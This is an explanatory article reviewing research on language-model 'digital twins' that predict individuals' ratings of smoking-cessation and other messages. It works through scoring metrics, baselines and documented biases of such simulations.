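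Fine-tuning worked best when the researchers trained a model on some conditions of an experiment and tested it on the others. The distance between predicted and real distributions fell by 71%. In a study of messages, each message is a condition, so a health agency with ratings of a hundred old messages might use them to improve predictions for the next twenty.

Fine-tuning a model doesn't make up for knowing little about the person. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would have to predict. With interviews and surveys as input, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. With only demographics as input, the same training gave 62.2%, which is lower than the model scored with interviews and surveys before training. A team that can make only one improvement should collect better data on its audience and use a model without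 fine-tuning.

### Asking for a number or for words

The simplest way to get a rating is to ask for a number from 1 to 5. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive, found that this can produce very inaccurate ratings. They had 57 surveys, each about a different new personal care product, in which 9,300 Americans in total said how likely they were to buy the product. Most people answered 4 or 5. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product slides along with demographic personas, and the models nearly always answered 3.

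They then let the models reply in their own words and converted the replies to ratings in two ways. In the first, the same model read the reply and picked a number. The second, which they call *semantic similarity rating*, uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They wrote a reference statement for each point on the scale, from very unlikely to buy to very likely, and measured how similar the reply's embedding was to each statement's.

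Maya's twin might reply, "That could take my mind off it for a few minutes, and I usually have water with me." Suppose the reply's similarity to the five reference statements, from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful", is 0.62, 0.66, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.70. The values are close because all the statements are about the same subject. Subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.04, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0%, 12%, 27%, 36% and 24%, and the average rating is 3.7. Maier and colleagues averaged the probabilities over six sets of reference statements, because a single set can be worded oddly.

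They scored GPT-4o on how well it ranked the products and how closely its spread of answers resembled the real one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| How GPT-4o gave its rating | Ranking of products | Similarity of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| A number | about 80% | 0.26 |
| Free text, which the same model then rated | 85% | 0.72 |
| Free text, rated by similarity | 90% | 0.88 |

The 90% is the ratio of two correlations. The researchers split the participants in each survey into two random halves and calculated how strongly the products' average ratings in one half correlated with those in the other. They then correlated the simulated averages with one of the halves, and this second correlation was 90% as large as the first. If the two halves correlated at 0.70, for instance, the simulated averages would correlate with the real ones at 0.63. The study did not test individual predictions,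 so the 90% does not mean that the model predicted 90% of people's answers.

A predictor could score above 100%, although Maier and colleagues call the correlation between the halves a theoretical maximum. Each half contains sampling error, so a predictor without it could correlate better with either half than the halves do with each other. If the halves correlated at 0.64, the products' true averages would correlate with either half at 0.80 under the usual assumptions, for a score of 125%. The researchers adjusted their reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the method might do worse on new ones.

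A team that checks only whether the distribution of ratings is realistic can choose a version that is worse at telling good products from bad ones. When the same researchers left out the personas, Gemini's distribution matched the real one even better (0.91), because it rated almost everything 4 or 5, as people did. But its score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%.

Ahnert and colleagues reached a different conclusion about free text. They generated 32 million answers using ten open models and eight answer methods, and compared them with four political surveys from the US and Germany. Making the model choose one of the permitted answers worked best for predicting individuals' votes. Letting it write freely and then classify its own text did slightly worse and took far more computing. Asking the model for a probability for every option worked best for predicting the distribution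 of answers in a group. They didn't test similarity rating, and choosing a party is a different task from rating a product, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the conversion step separately, on 69 texts with a known intended rating. Similarity rating found the exact rating in 65% to 67% of cases, compared with 83% to 87% for language models that read the text and picked a number. Similarity rating did 29 points better with reference statements in everyday language than with formal survey phrases. Vera Pichardo still favours similarity rating because when a model scores its own text, the scoring isn't independent. The concern is reasonable, but GPT-4o showed nearly the same pattern of errors when it scored text by Claude, so using a second language model is unlikely to solve the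 problem.

For Maya, then, it makes sense to have the model choose one of the five labels. Asking for the probability of each label works better for forecasting how ratings will spread over a whole audience. Doudkin found that when simulated respondents ticked the options that applied to them, 66 of 128 options got no ticks in panels of up to 500. With two of the five models, no simulated respondent had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. Stated probabilities left no option empty, which is almost guaranteed because any number above zero counts. But they also brought the totals 4.5 to 7.3 points closer to the real ones on surveys that didn't limit the number of choices.

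Whichever method a team uses, it should plot the predicted ratings next to some real ones, because the model's ratings may not cluster in the middle as GPT-4o's did. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three newer models predict whether 340 Americans agreed that vaccines are safe. About a quarter of the respondents chose the neutral answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted it for only 5% of them all, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and GPT-5.4-mini for none. Telling such a model not to default to the middle, as Han and colleagues did in some of their prompts, would probably make its predictions worse.

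### Averaging over answers, wordings and people

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks its words partly at random. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) put the same questions to 30 simulated respondents 20 times with each of 31 models. Reliability between runs, where 1 means identical answers, ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, and most leading models were near 0.90. A few repeats are enough for a model with reliability near 0.90. If the model is less stable, asking ten times and taking the most common answer, as in Huang and Lee's study, gives a steadier result. Repeating the question does not correct any error the model makes every time.

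Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal how much its wording matters. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reworded a prompt in two ways without changing its information. Scores for how well the simulations reproduced known findings differed by 1.3 to 13.3 points between the three versions, depending on the model and the study. Variation that large could easily hide the difference between two decent messages.

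Trying several prompt wordings and keeping the one that agrees best with the real answers can mislead, as Huang and Lee show. When they moved political party to the top of the profile and wrote the prompt like a formal survey record, all three models better matched individuals' confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. Agreement rose most for GPT-5.4-mini, by 0.18 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But formal prompts made Claude's overall distribution of answers less realistic. In 8 of the 23 comparisons where agreement rose, the squared errors also grew, and the agreement score improved only because the predictions were more spread out. A team that tunes its wording should do so on one set of people and report results for another.

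It is usually safer to write several reasonable versions of the prompt in advance and average the results. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) discusses this remedy for experiments in which personas compare two versions of something. Every message should be tested with the same set of prompts. Otherwise, one message could win only because its prompt happened to favor it.

Averaging over many twins gives a prediction for a whole audience. If one twin rates a message too high and another too low, their errors cancel, so the average can be accurate even when the individual predictions are poor. Errors that the twins share don't cancel, however many twins there are. If the model rates polite messages higher than smokers do, 301 twins will all overrate them. Researchers have found systematic distortions of this kind, which is a reason to check the averages against human ratings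 too.

Suppose the researchers ask the twin for Maya's rating of the glass-of-water message, wording the question five ways, and get 4, 4, 3, 4 and 5. The prediction is 4, or "very helpful". Maya had rated the message 5, so the twin correctly predicted that she would like it but was one point too low. Using the average of her four earlier ratings of distraction messages, 4.25, would have been slightly closer and needed no language model.

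## Reading a test of twins on smoking-cessation messages

For Maya, the average of her own earlier ratings came slightly closer than her twin. To learn whether twins usually do better, researchers have to compare many predictions with real ratings and with the predictions of simpler methods. Han and colleagues made part of this comparison with the Hopkins panel. For each of the 301 smokers, they used seven of the ten rated messages as the rating history and held out the other three.

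The twins predicted smokers' answers to three questions. One asked smokers to rate a message's content, "that is, the words and meaning", from very poor to very good. The other two asked how helpful the message would be for coping with an urge and for quitting or reducing smoking. These two matter more here because ratings of a message's effect on the smoker are a better guide to its influence than ratings of its content.

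The two statistical methods, logistic regression and a *random forest*, learned to predict ratings from smokers' characteristics, such as gender and motivation to quit. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. In *zero-shot* prompting, a language model got a smoker's characteristics and the new message but no example ratings. *Few-shot* prompting added two examples per question from the training data, one with the highest rating and one with the lowest. Both prompts create personas, since they contain no evidence of the smoker's own taste. The twin prompt added the smoker's rating history. A hybrid version also gave the model the random forest's prediction, with a warning that it could be wrong.

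The team ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, xAI's Grok-4-Fast and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better.

### Four ways to score a prediction

The ten held-out ratings below come from several invented smokers. A twin predicts each rating, and a much simpler method always predicts 4.

| Rating | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
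|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Twin | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

*Exact accuracy* is the share of predictions that match the real rating. The twin scores 0.5 and the constant prediction 0.4.

*Directional accuracy* treats ratings of 1 and 2 as low, 3 as middle, and 4 and 5 as high. The twin scores 0.8 on this measure. The constant prediction scores 0.6 because six of the ten ratings are high, even though it doesn't distinguish between messages.

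*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. To estimate that agreement, researchers multiply the share of real ratings at each point of the scale by the share of predictions at that point, then add up the results. In the example, 40% of the real ratings and 40% of the twin's predictions are 4s, which contributes 0.16 to a total of 0.26. Kappa is the twin's improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is (0.5 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or 0.32. The constant prediction has a kappa of 0 because its accuracy and its chance agreement are both 0.4.

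*F1* is calculated separately for each rating, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the rating 4, precision is the share of predicted 4s that were really 4s, and recall is the share of real 4s that the method found. The constant prediction has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1 for this rating, so its F1 is 0.57. Its F1 is 0 for every other rating. *Macro-F1* is the average of the five F1 values, which is 0.11 for the constant prediction and 0.43 for the twin. It penalises methods that ignore rare ratings, but a few cases can change it a lot. For example, the twin's F1 for the rating 1 is 0 because it missed the only real 1.

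### What the rating history added

Han and colleagues' best twins had an exact accuracy of 0.49 for content, 0.45 for coping and 0.49 for quitting. Their directional accuracy was 0.75, 0.66 and 0.70, respectively. Han and colleagues report that twins were on average 12 percentage points more accurate than zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and 13 points more accurate than the statistical methods.

The best scores are the highest from at least ten combinations of model and twin prompt. Since each score depends partly on luck, the highest probably overestimates how well that combination would do on new messages. Averages over the five models give a better idea of what to expect. The table compares these averages for the zero-shot prompt with all 23 characteristics and for a twin prompt without the random forest's prediction.

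| Question | Exact: zero-shot average | Exact: twin average | Exact: best twin | Directional: zero-shot average | Directional: twin average | Directional: best twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Coping | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Quitting | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The history clearly helped. The twins' kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.26, and its 95% interval excluded zero for every model and question. For the zero-shot and few-shot prompts, the interval excluded zero in only 3 of 30 cases, and chance alone would produce one or two. But even a kappa of 0.26 is low, and a twin at that level is often wrong about a particular person's response to a particular message.

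For content, directional accuracy is misleading. Zero-shot prompts already scored between 0.63 and 0.69 because most ratings were favourable. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.69 with a kappa of 0.004, about what a model would get by calling nearly every message good. Adding the history raised GPT-5's directional accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.67, and no model gained more than four percentage points. Exact accuracy rose more, so the history mainly helped the twins predict where a smoker's content rating would fall within a broad category, such as "good" or "very good".

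For quitting, adding a history raised GPT-5's directional accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.26 to 0.64. These gains are far too large to be luck, but they partly reflect how badly the two models did without a history, when they were right less often than the one time in three expected from picking low, middle or high at random. Gemini-2.5-Pro started at 0.60 and gained only six percentage points.

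The wording of the scale probably explains part of GPT-5's poor zero-shot predictions. A short text message could reasonably be called "somewhat helpful" or "moderately helpful" for giving up cigarettes, but the scoring counts the first as low and the second as middle. The panel's members, who were all trying to quit or intended to within a month, were more generous, and Hamoud and colleagues found an average rating of 3.62 for quitting. A model given a few past ratings could correct for predicting too low. That correction is useful, but it largely reflects the panel as a whole, and raising all of GPT-5's zero-shot predictions by a point might have had much the same effect. A comparison with zero-shot predictions corrected in this way would show more clearly what the model learned about individuals.

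The zero-shot and twin prompts differed in their instructions as well as in whether they included the smoker's history. The zero-shot prompt had an instruction to favour extreme ratings when a message strongly suited or clashed with the smoker's profile, while the twin prompt had one to stay faithful to the smoker's past ratings. To isolate the effect of the history, researchers would need to compare results from the twin prompt with and without the history, keeping everything else the same.

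The twins' predictions were also more spread out across the scale, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the twins are sensitive to individual differences. Spread is weak evidence of that, because random predictions would be spread out too. The kappa values are better evidence, since wrong guesses don't raise them.

The test also seems smaller than the design suggests. Three held-out messages for each of 301 smokers would give 903 predictions per question, and an exact accuracy of 0.44 would then have a 95% interval of about three points either way. The intervals in the appendix extend more than five points, which fits about 320 predictions. The twins' accuracies also all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 322 for content and 323 for coping and quitting, while those for zero-shot and few-shot prompts match whole numbers out of 274. The two groups of methods were therefore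 probably scored on different sets of ratings. This difference couldn't explain GPT-5's gain of 37 points on quitting, but it could easily explain a gain of two or three points on content.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing ratings at random from the test set, as if each rating were independent. But several ratings can come from the same smoker, and if her twin is wrong about how generously she rates messages in general, its predictions for her will tend to be all too high or all too low.

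### The missing comparison

Among the methods Han and colleagues compared, only the twins had access to a smoker's earlier ratings. The results therefore show that those ratings are useful, but not that using them requires a language model. An obvious alternative, which the comparison did not include, is to predict that each smoker will repeat their most common earlier rating. Maya's was 4, which she gave to three of her seven earlier messages, so this method would predict 4 for all three held-out messages.

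The statistical baselines were easy to beat. Their exact accuracies were between 0.30 and 0.38, about the same as the 0.37 that GPT-4o-mini got on content by giving nearly the same answer every time. This is unsurprising, since smokers' characteristics are weak predictors of how they will rate a message. In Hamoud and colleagues' analysis, an extra point of motivation to quit, on a five-point scale, was associated with only a 0.23-point higher rating for quitting. Psychological flexibility, the ability to accept unpleasant thoughts and feelings, had practically no relation to the ratings. A fairer test would also give the random forest each smoker's average earlier rating.

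Statistical methods can perform about as well as digital twins when they have relevant data. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, twins with a full set of personal information were only about as good as XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, trained on an average of about 75 human responses.

People who study recommendations have long compared their systems with the average of a person's past ratings. *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?* (2023) included this comparison in a test of language models. In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, Ryu and Yanaka (2025) gave eight models five of a person's earlier reviews and ratings, and had them predict the person's rating of a new film, book or recipe. OpenAI's o3 had a smaller error than the person's average on films, but the average beat the language models on books and recipes.

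Ryu and Yanaka point out that most book and recipe ratings were at or near the top of the scale, where always predicting a high rating works well. The Hopkins ratings also lean towards the favourable end, though less strongly. The test also favoured the average because it penalised squared errors, which rewards cautious predictions between the points of the scale. Han and colleagues scored exact matches, so the fairest equivalent of the average in their study is the most common earlier rating.

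If repeating that rating gave an exact accuracy of about 0.45, the language models would have added almost none. If it gave 0.35, the twins would have gained some accuracy from the messages or from how the smoker reacted to similar ones. The team could check this with the ratings it already has, without recruiting anyone or running a model.

A related check is to keep a smoker's seven ratings but attach them to the wrong messages. If the twin predicts just as well, it is using only how high or low the person tends to rate. Ryu and Yanaka ran a similar check with films, keeping people's past scores but pairing them with other people's reviews.

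In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models complete a 60-question personality test as those people. They compared the results with the answers the models gave without any posts, and with values based on how people in general score, a kind of comparison the smoking study lacks. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did better for people near the middle of a trait than for those at the extremes, which can make the average error look good even when a model hardly distinguishes one person from another. The smokers' past ratings were much more relevant to the task than Facebook posts are to a personality test, so the ratings may well have helped Han and colleagues' twins more. But the smoking study's results should also be broken down by whether a smoker usually gives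 high, middling or low ratings.

### Why one past rating did almost as well as seven

Han and colleagues' twins were about as accurate with one past rating as with seven. One reason could be that people differ so much in how generously they rate. Hamoud and colleagues' published standard errors imply that differences between people account for roughly 40% to 50% of the variation in the Hopkins panel's ratings. The rest comes from the messages, individual reactions to them and noise.

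Seven ratings should give a better estimate than a single rating would of how generously a smoker rates messages. If 45% of the variation in ratings lies between people, one rating correlates at about 0.45 with the same person's rating of another message, and the average of seven correlates at about 0.62. So even a twin that learned only how generously its smoker rates should have improved as its history grew.

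The improvement probably doesn't show because exact accuracy is an insensitive measure. If ratings followed a bell curve with the spread seen in the coping ratings, going from one past rating to seven would raise exact accuracy by only about four points, which a test with some 320 predictions could easily miss. Han and colleagues note that F1 and kappa varied more than accuracy did.

The models may also have made poor use of the longer histories. Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving models more of a person's posts did not systematically reduce the models' errors. Seven messages drawn at random from 124 may include none that resemble the one to be rated, which could matter because Ryu and Yanaka's models predicted film ratings better when the earlier films were similar to the new one.

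An app could therefore ask new users about a few messages chosen to differ from one another, rather than a few chosen at random. It could also ask them to write a sentence about each. When Ryu and Yanaka gave models people's written reviews as well as their past scores, the models ranked items better in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. The reviews helped even when the earlier films were unlike the new one. Film reviews are much longer than anything a smoker is likely to type into an app, so the gain there might be smaller.

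### Could the twins choose better messages?

Always predicting a smoker's most common rating gives every message the same score for that smoker, so this method can't be used to choose between messages, even if it is accurate. A twin that is no more accurate could still be useful if it ranked the messages correctly for each smoker. Accuracy and kappa don't show whether a twin does this, because a method can score well on both by learning which smokers give high ratings.

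Han and colleagues addressed the practical question more directly with a *top-K* test. The twins selected the K messages with the highest predicted ratings, and the researchers averaged the ratings people had actually given those messages. They compared this average with those from random selection and from an "oracle" that selected using the real ratings. The twins' choices had higher average ratings than random ones on all three questions, with Grok and GPT-5 doing best. The twins' average was less than half a point below the oracle's on the five-point scale, and the gap narrowed as K increased.

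The gap would narrow as K grows even if the twins had no skill, because every method has to select more of the same messages. Once K includes all of them, the twins, the oracle and random selection have identical averages. The results for the smallest values of K are therefore the most informative, especially for an app that sends one message at a time. A gap of half a point is also not obviously small. Hamoud and colleagues found a similar gap between men's and women's ratings for coping, and considered it a reason to revise the messages for women.

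However, the oracle is an unfair standard because it selects messages after seeing the ratings, which depend partly on who happened to give them and in what mood. No method that has to predict the ratings could match it, not even a perfect twin.

Differences in how generously smokers rate messages could also inflate the twins' advantage over random selection. If about 320 held-out ratings cover 124 messages, each message has only two or three on average. A message rated by two generous smokers will look good whatever its wording. Those smokers' twins would predict high ratings because they reflect the smokers' generosity, and would appear to have found a good message. Any test that pools ratings from different people has this problem. It disappears if each twin ranks only the messages its own person rated, or if researchers first subtract each person's average rating.

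The most informative test for an app would take pairs of held-out messages that the same smoker rated differently and count how often the twin correctly picks the one the smoker rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and knowing that a smoker tends to give high ratings would not help the twin. Three held-out messages provide up to three such pairs per smoker, though many smokers will have given two or more of them the same rating.

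A twin should also have to predict a smoker's rating of a message more accurately than the average rating from other smokers does. This average is easy to get when a panel has already rated the message, but it doesn't exist for a newly written one, where a twin would be most useful. Twins should also be compared with *recommender systems*, which suggest items based on people's past ratings or behaviour. In *Evaluating the use of a recommender system for selecting optimal messages*, Chen, Houston and colleagues studied one that chose messages for people who wanted to stop smoking. Testing a twin against such a system would show whether a language model's ability to read the messages improves on predictions made from patterns in the ratings.

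### What the smokers' ratings cannot settle

Han and colleagues suggest that human inconsistency limits what any model could achieve. The repeated surveys they cite, by Park and colleagues and by Toubia and colleagues, covered general questions. People may be less consistent about whether a text message is "very" or "extremely" helpful. If so, an exact accuracy of 0.49 could be closer to the limit than it looks. Han and colleagues recommend collecting repeated ratings of the same messages, which would show where the limit is.

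Adding a label for whether a message was about distraction or acceptance improved the models' accuracy only modestly, and adding numerical representations of the messages' meaning did not meaningfully improve it. The models may already have captured what matters in the text, or these short messages may be too alike for their wording to explain much of the difference in ratings.

Han and colleagues also warn that 301 members of an online market research panel may not represent other smokers. All 301 wanted to quit soon, and about two thirds said they were very or extremely motivated. A health agency that wants to reach smokers who are not thinking about quitting would need to build and test twins of those smokers. Such smokers would probably give more low ratings, which were the rarest in this panel and so the hardest to test.

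The study did not measure behaviour, so it can't show whether messages that a twin rates highly reduce the urge to smoke in the person it models, let alone whether that person quits. The trial by Thrul and colleagues could help to answer the question about urges, because its app asks about the urge to smoke soon after sending a message. If participants also rated a few messages at the start, the researchers could build a twin of each participant and check whether urges fell more after the messages that the twin had rated highly.

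## Checking whether twins answer as their people do

Han and colleagues tested twins on one kind of question, with people who all wanted to stop smoking. Tests on hundreds of other questions show more of the errors twins make. How much each error matters depends on what a team uses the twins for. A health agency choosing one message for everybody needs the average rating of each message. If it worries about annoying a minority, it also needs the spread of ratings. An app that chooses a message for each user needs that user's own answer.

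### Right about the group, wrong about its members

Suppose three light smokers and three heavy smokers rate a message from 1 to 7, and a team builds four sets of twins to predict their ratings.

| | Light smokers | Heavy smokers | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with real ratings | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real ratings** | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 1.3 | | |
| Flat twins | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | none | 1.0 |
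| Shuffled twins | 5, 2, 4 | 4, 6, 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Stereotyped twins | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| Generous twins | 7, 6, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 5 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.0 |

The flat twins match the average exactly but don't distinguish between people. The shuffled twins also get the spread right, so a chart of their ratings would look identical to a chart of the real ones. But they are useless for predicting who likes the message, and they wrongly suggest that heavy smokers like it more. The stereotyped twins have the smallest average error and the right gap between the groups, but they can't distinguish one light smoker from another.

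The generous twins get the average rating wrong but still rank all six people correctly. Their error is the easiest to tolerate, because a few real ratings would reveal it and a uniform bias doesn't change the order of the messages.

### The funhouse-mirrors study

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) tested twins at most of these levels. They invited back the people who had answered Toubia and colleagues' 500 questions, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one of 19 new studies, on subjects such as news sharing, privacy and hiring algorithms. They then gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it answer the same new questions in the role of that person.

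The researchers preregistered the 164 outcomes and their main measure, committing to them in writing in advance. The main measure was the correlation, across people, between the twins' answers and the real ones, which averaged 0.197. If answers followed a bell curve, twins with that correlation would correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time.

The researchers repeated the predictions with less of the personal data to find out what it contributed. They had not preregistered this comparison. Accuracy includes partial credit for near misses, as in Toubia and colleagues' study.

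| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers raised the correlation by about a third but did not make the twins significantly more accurate than demographics alone. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. With the full data it might predict 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each person but puts them in the right order. In the actual results for this question, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins like these could help a campaign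 decide whom to contact, but would be less useful for predicting any one person's answer.

The twins' averages were also not very accurate. They missed the real averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten people. The usual 25 ratings per message would give a typical error of about 0.2. The twins' error is also larger than the typical difference between two versions of a message, which O'Keefe and Hoeken put at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The distortions described below suggest that the error varies with the content.

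GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did no better overall. The highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. Newer models may improve on this, but the data seem to be part of the problem. When the researchers trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the same personal data and up to 650 real answers to the question it had to predict, its correlation stayed below 0.29. 650 people is a small sample for learning from 500 variables, so this isn't a firm limit. Still, the twins sorted people as well as an XGBoost model trained on about 180 real answers, without seeing any answers to the new question.

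Correlations were lower for political questions, for questions where one answer sounds more respectable, and for outcomes that involved positive or negative evaluations. Ratings of antismoking messages are evaluations, and smokers may feel they ought to approve. However, these twins had no rating history, which was the most useful information in the smoking study.

### Five distortions and what they do to messages

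Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the errors. They found these by exploring the data, so the list is more tentative than the average correlation.

*Insufficient individuation* means twins stay too close to the answer the model would give for anybody. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A campaign could miss a minority that strongly dislikes a message, because hardly any twin would give it a low rating.

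Peng and colleagues propose the spread of twins' answers as a benchmark for progress. But as with fine-tuning, a more realistic spread can make individual predictions worse. If twins' answers have a correlation of 0.2 with people's, the predictions with the smallest squared error would have a fifth of the real spread. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) adjusted twins' answers to have the same distribution as people's, and the correlation with individuals' answers fell.

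*Stereotyping* means relying too heavily on demographics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with full data differed by an average of 0.132 from those of demographic personas and 0.252 from those of the people themselves. This comparison is not quite fair, because people's answers vary randomly in ways no model could predict, so even good predictions would tend to be closer to one another than to the real answers. An earlier version of *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence from a study of marketplace fees, in which twins exaggerated liberals' support for regulating the fees. A campaign against hidden charges that tested its messages on such twins could neglect the liberals who still needed persuading.

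*Representation bias* means that twins are more accurate for some people than for others. They did better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. This is a problem for antismoking campaigns, because Americans with less education and lower incomes are more likely to smoke.

*Ideological bias* pushes answers in a consistent direction. Twins were more willing than the people they model to pay taxes for healthcare, more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and less likely to see online targeting as intrusive. A team testing a personalised message on twins could therefore underestimate how much its audience would resent being targeted. When rating creativity, the twins also marked ideas down for coming from humans, so they would be a poor guide to whether people mind a message written by AI.

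*Hyper-rationality* means that twins' answers show more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they model. The twins answered factual questions almost perfectly. This matters for messages meant to teach something, such as Chang and colleagues' messages about lesser-known harms of smoking. A twin may respond as if a harm were already familiar when the smoker has never heard of it.

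Zhang and Ma found a more extreme case in a vaccination scenario that tests for omission bias, the tendency to prefer a risk from doing nothing to a smaller risk from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did, depending on which of five models they were built with. A health agency relying on those twins would conclude that hardly anyone needed persuading. Of the 16 such effects found in the human sample, each model reproduced between 5 and 11. None of the DeepSeek models, including the one that reproduced 11, showed the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Message writers often have to choose between those two framings.

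Twins can also repeat published findings instead of predicting how their audience will respond. Peng and colleagues reminded people and twins to think about accuracy. The reminder clearly made twins less willing to share false entertainment headlines relative to true ones, as earlier research would predict, but it did not reliably do so for people. Writing about gratitude or a lack of control also changed the feelings twins reported more than it changed people's, which is a reason to distrust twins that respond strongly to an emotional appeal.

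Knowing people well doesn't help much in anticipating such errors. The researchers asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for people and for twins. The actual effect fell within the 95% interval of the experts' predictions in all five experiments for people, but in only two for twins.

### Groups that are too united

The Pew Research Center tested twins on public opinion. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that they did poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

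One mechanism could produce both errors. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans find a message convincing. If a model gives each twin the more common answer in that person's party, all of the Democrats' twins and none of the Republicans' twins will find it convincing. The gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100, and all disagreement within each party disappears. Each prediction is still the best guess from party alone, and 60% of them are correct.

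*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys and found that the models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. They also rarely identified which groups differed most. A team therefore can't fix the problem by shrinking every predicted gap by the same amount. Ratto used demographic personas, and their answers for groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. Any team that wants to segment its audience using a simulated one should make the same comparison. The models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, including people with low incomes and little education, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' results for twins.

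Twins seem to find new questions harder than familiar ones. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes models as severely lacking on novel questions of public opinion. Verasight surveys real people, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the problem is plausible, and a newly written message is always a novel question. Twins may also be slow to reflect events. When Zhang and Ma used models to predict answers people gave during the COVID-19 pandemic, adding the date and news of the time changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for three of the four models.

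### Reactions to social media posts

Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media*, tested predictions closer to what a campaign needs. They asked 1,511 Serbian adults how they would react to 56 posts about politics, news, entertainment and everyday life. They also gave 27 language models profiles of the same people and had the models predict their reactions. Some profiles contained only demographics, and others added attitudes, habits and personality.

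The models predicted 70.7% of the individual reactions correctly (like, dislike, comment, share or no reaction), but predicting that every reaction would be absent would have been correct 79.3% of the time. They predicted "no reaction" in only 17% of cases, although people chose it in 30%. This is a serious limitation for anyone testing messages, because real people ignore much of what they see, while a model has to process everything in its prompt.

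In a second test, the researchers kept only the posts that a participant had liked or disliked. GPT-5.2, the best of four models, was right 67.0% of the time. Always predicting a like would have scored 69.7%. Bojić and colleagues therefore rely on the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is the correlation between prediction and reality when each has only two possible values. It is 1 if every prediction is right, 0 if predictions are unrelated to reality and −1 if every prediction is wrong. The rates they report for GPT-5.2 imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 reactions:

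| | Predicted like | Predicted dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Person liked the post | 484 | 213 |
| Person disliked the post | 117 | 186 |

The numerator of the MCC is the product of the two correct counts minus the product of the two wrong ones, or 484 × 186 − 213 × 117 = 65,103. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals (697, 303, 601 and 399), or about 225,000, so the MCC is 0.29. Always predicting a like gets an MCC of 0 by convention.

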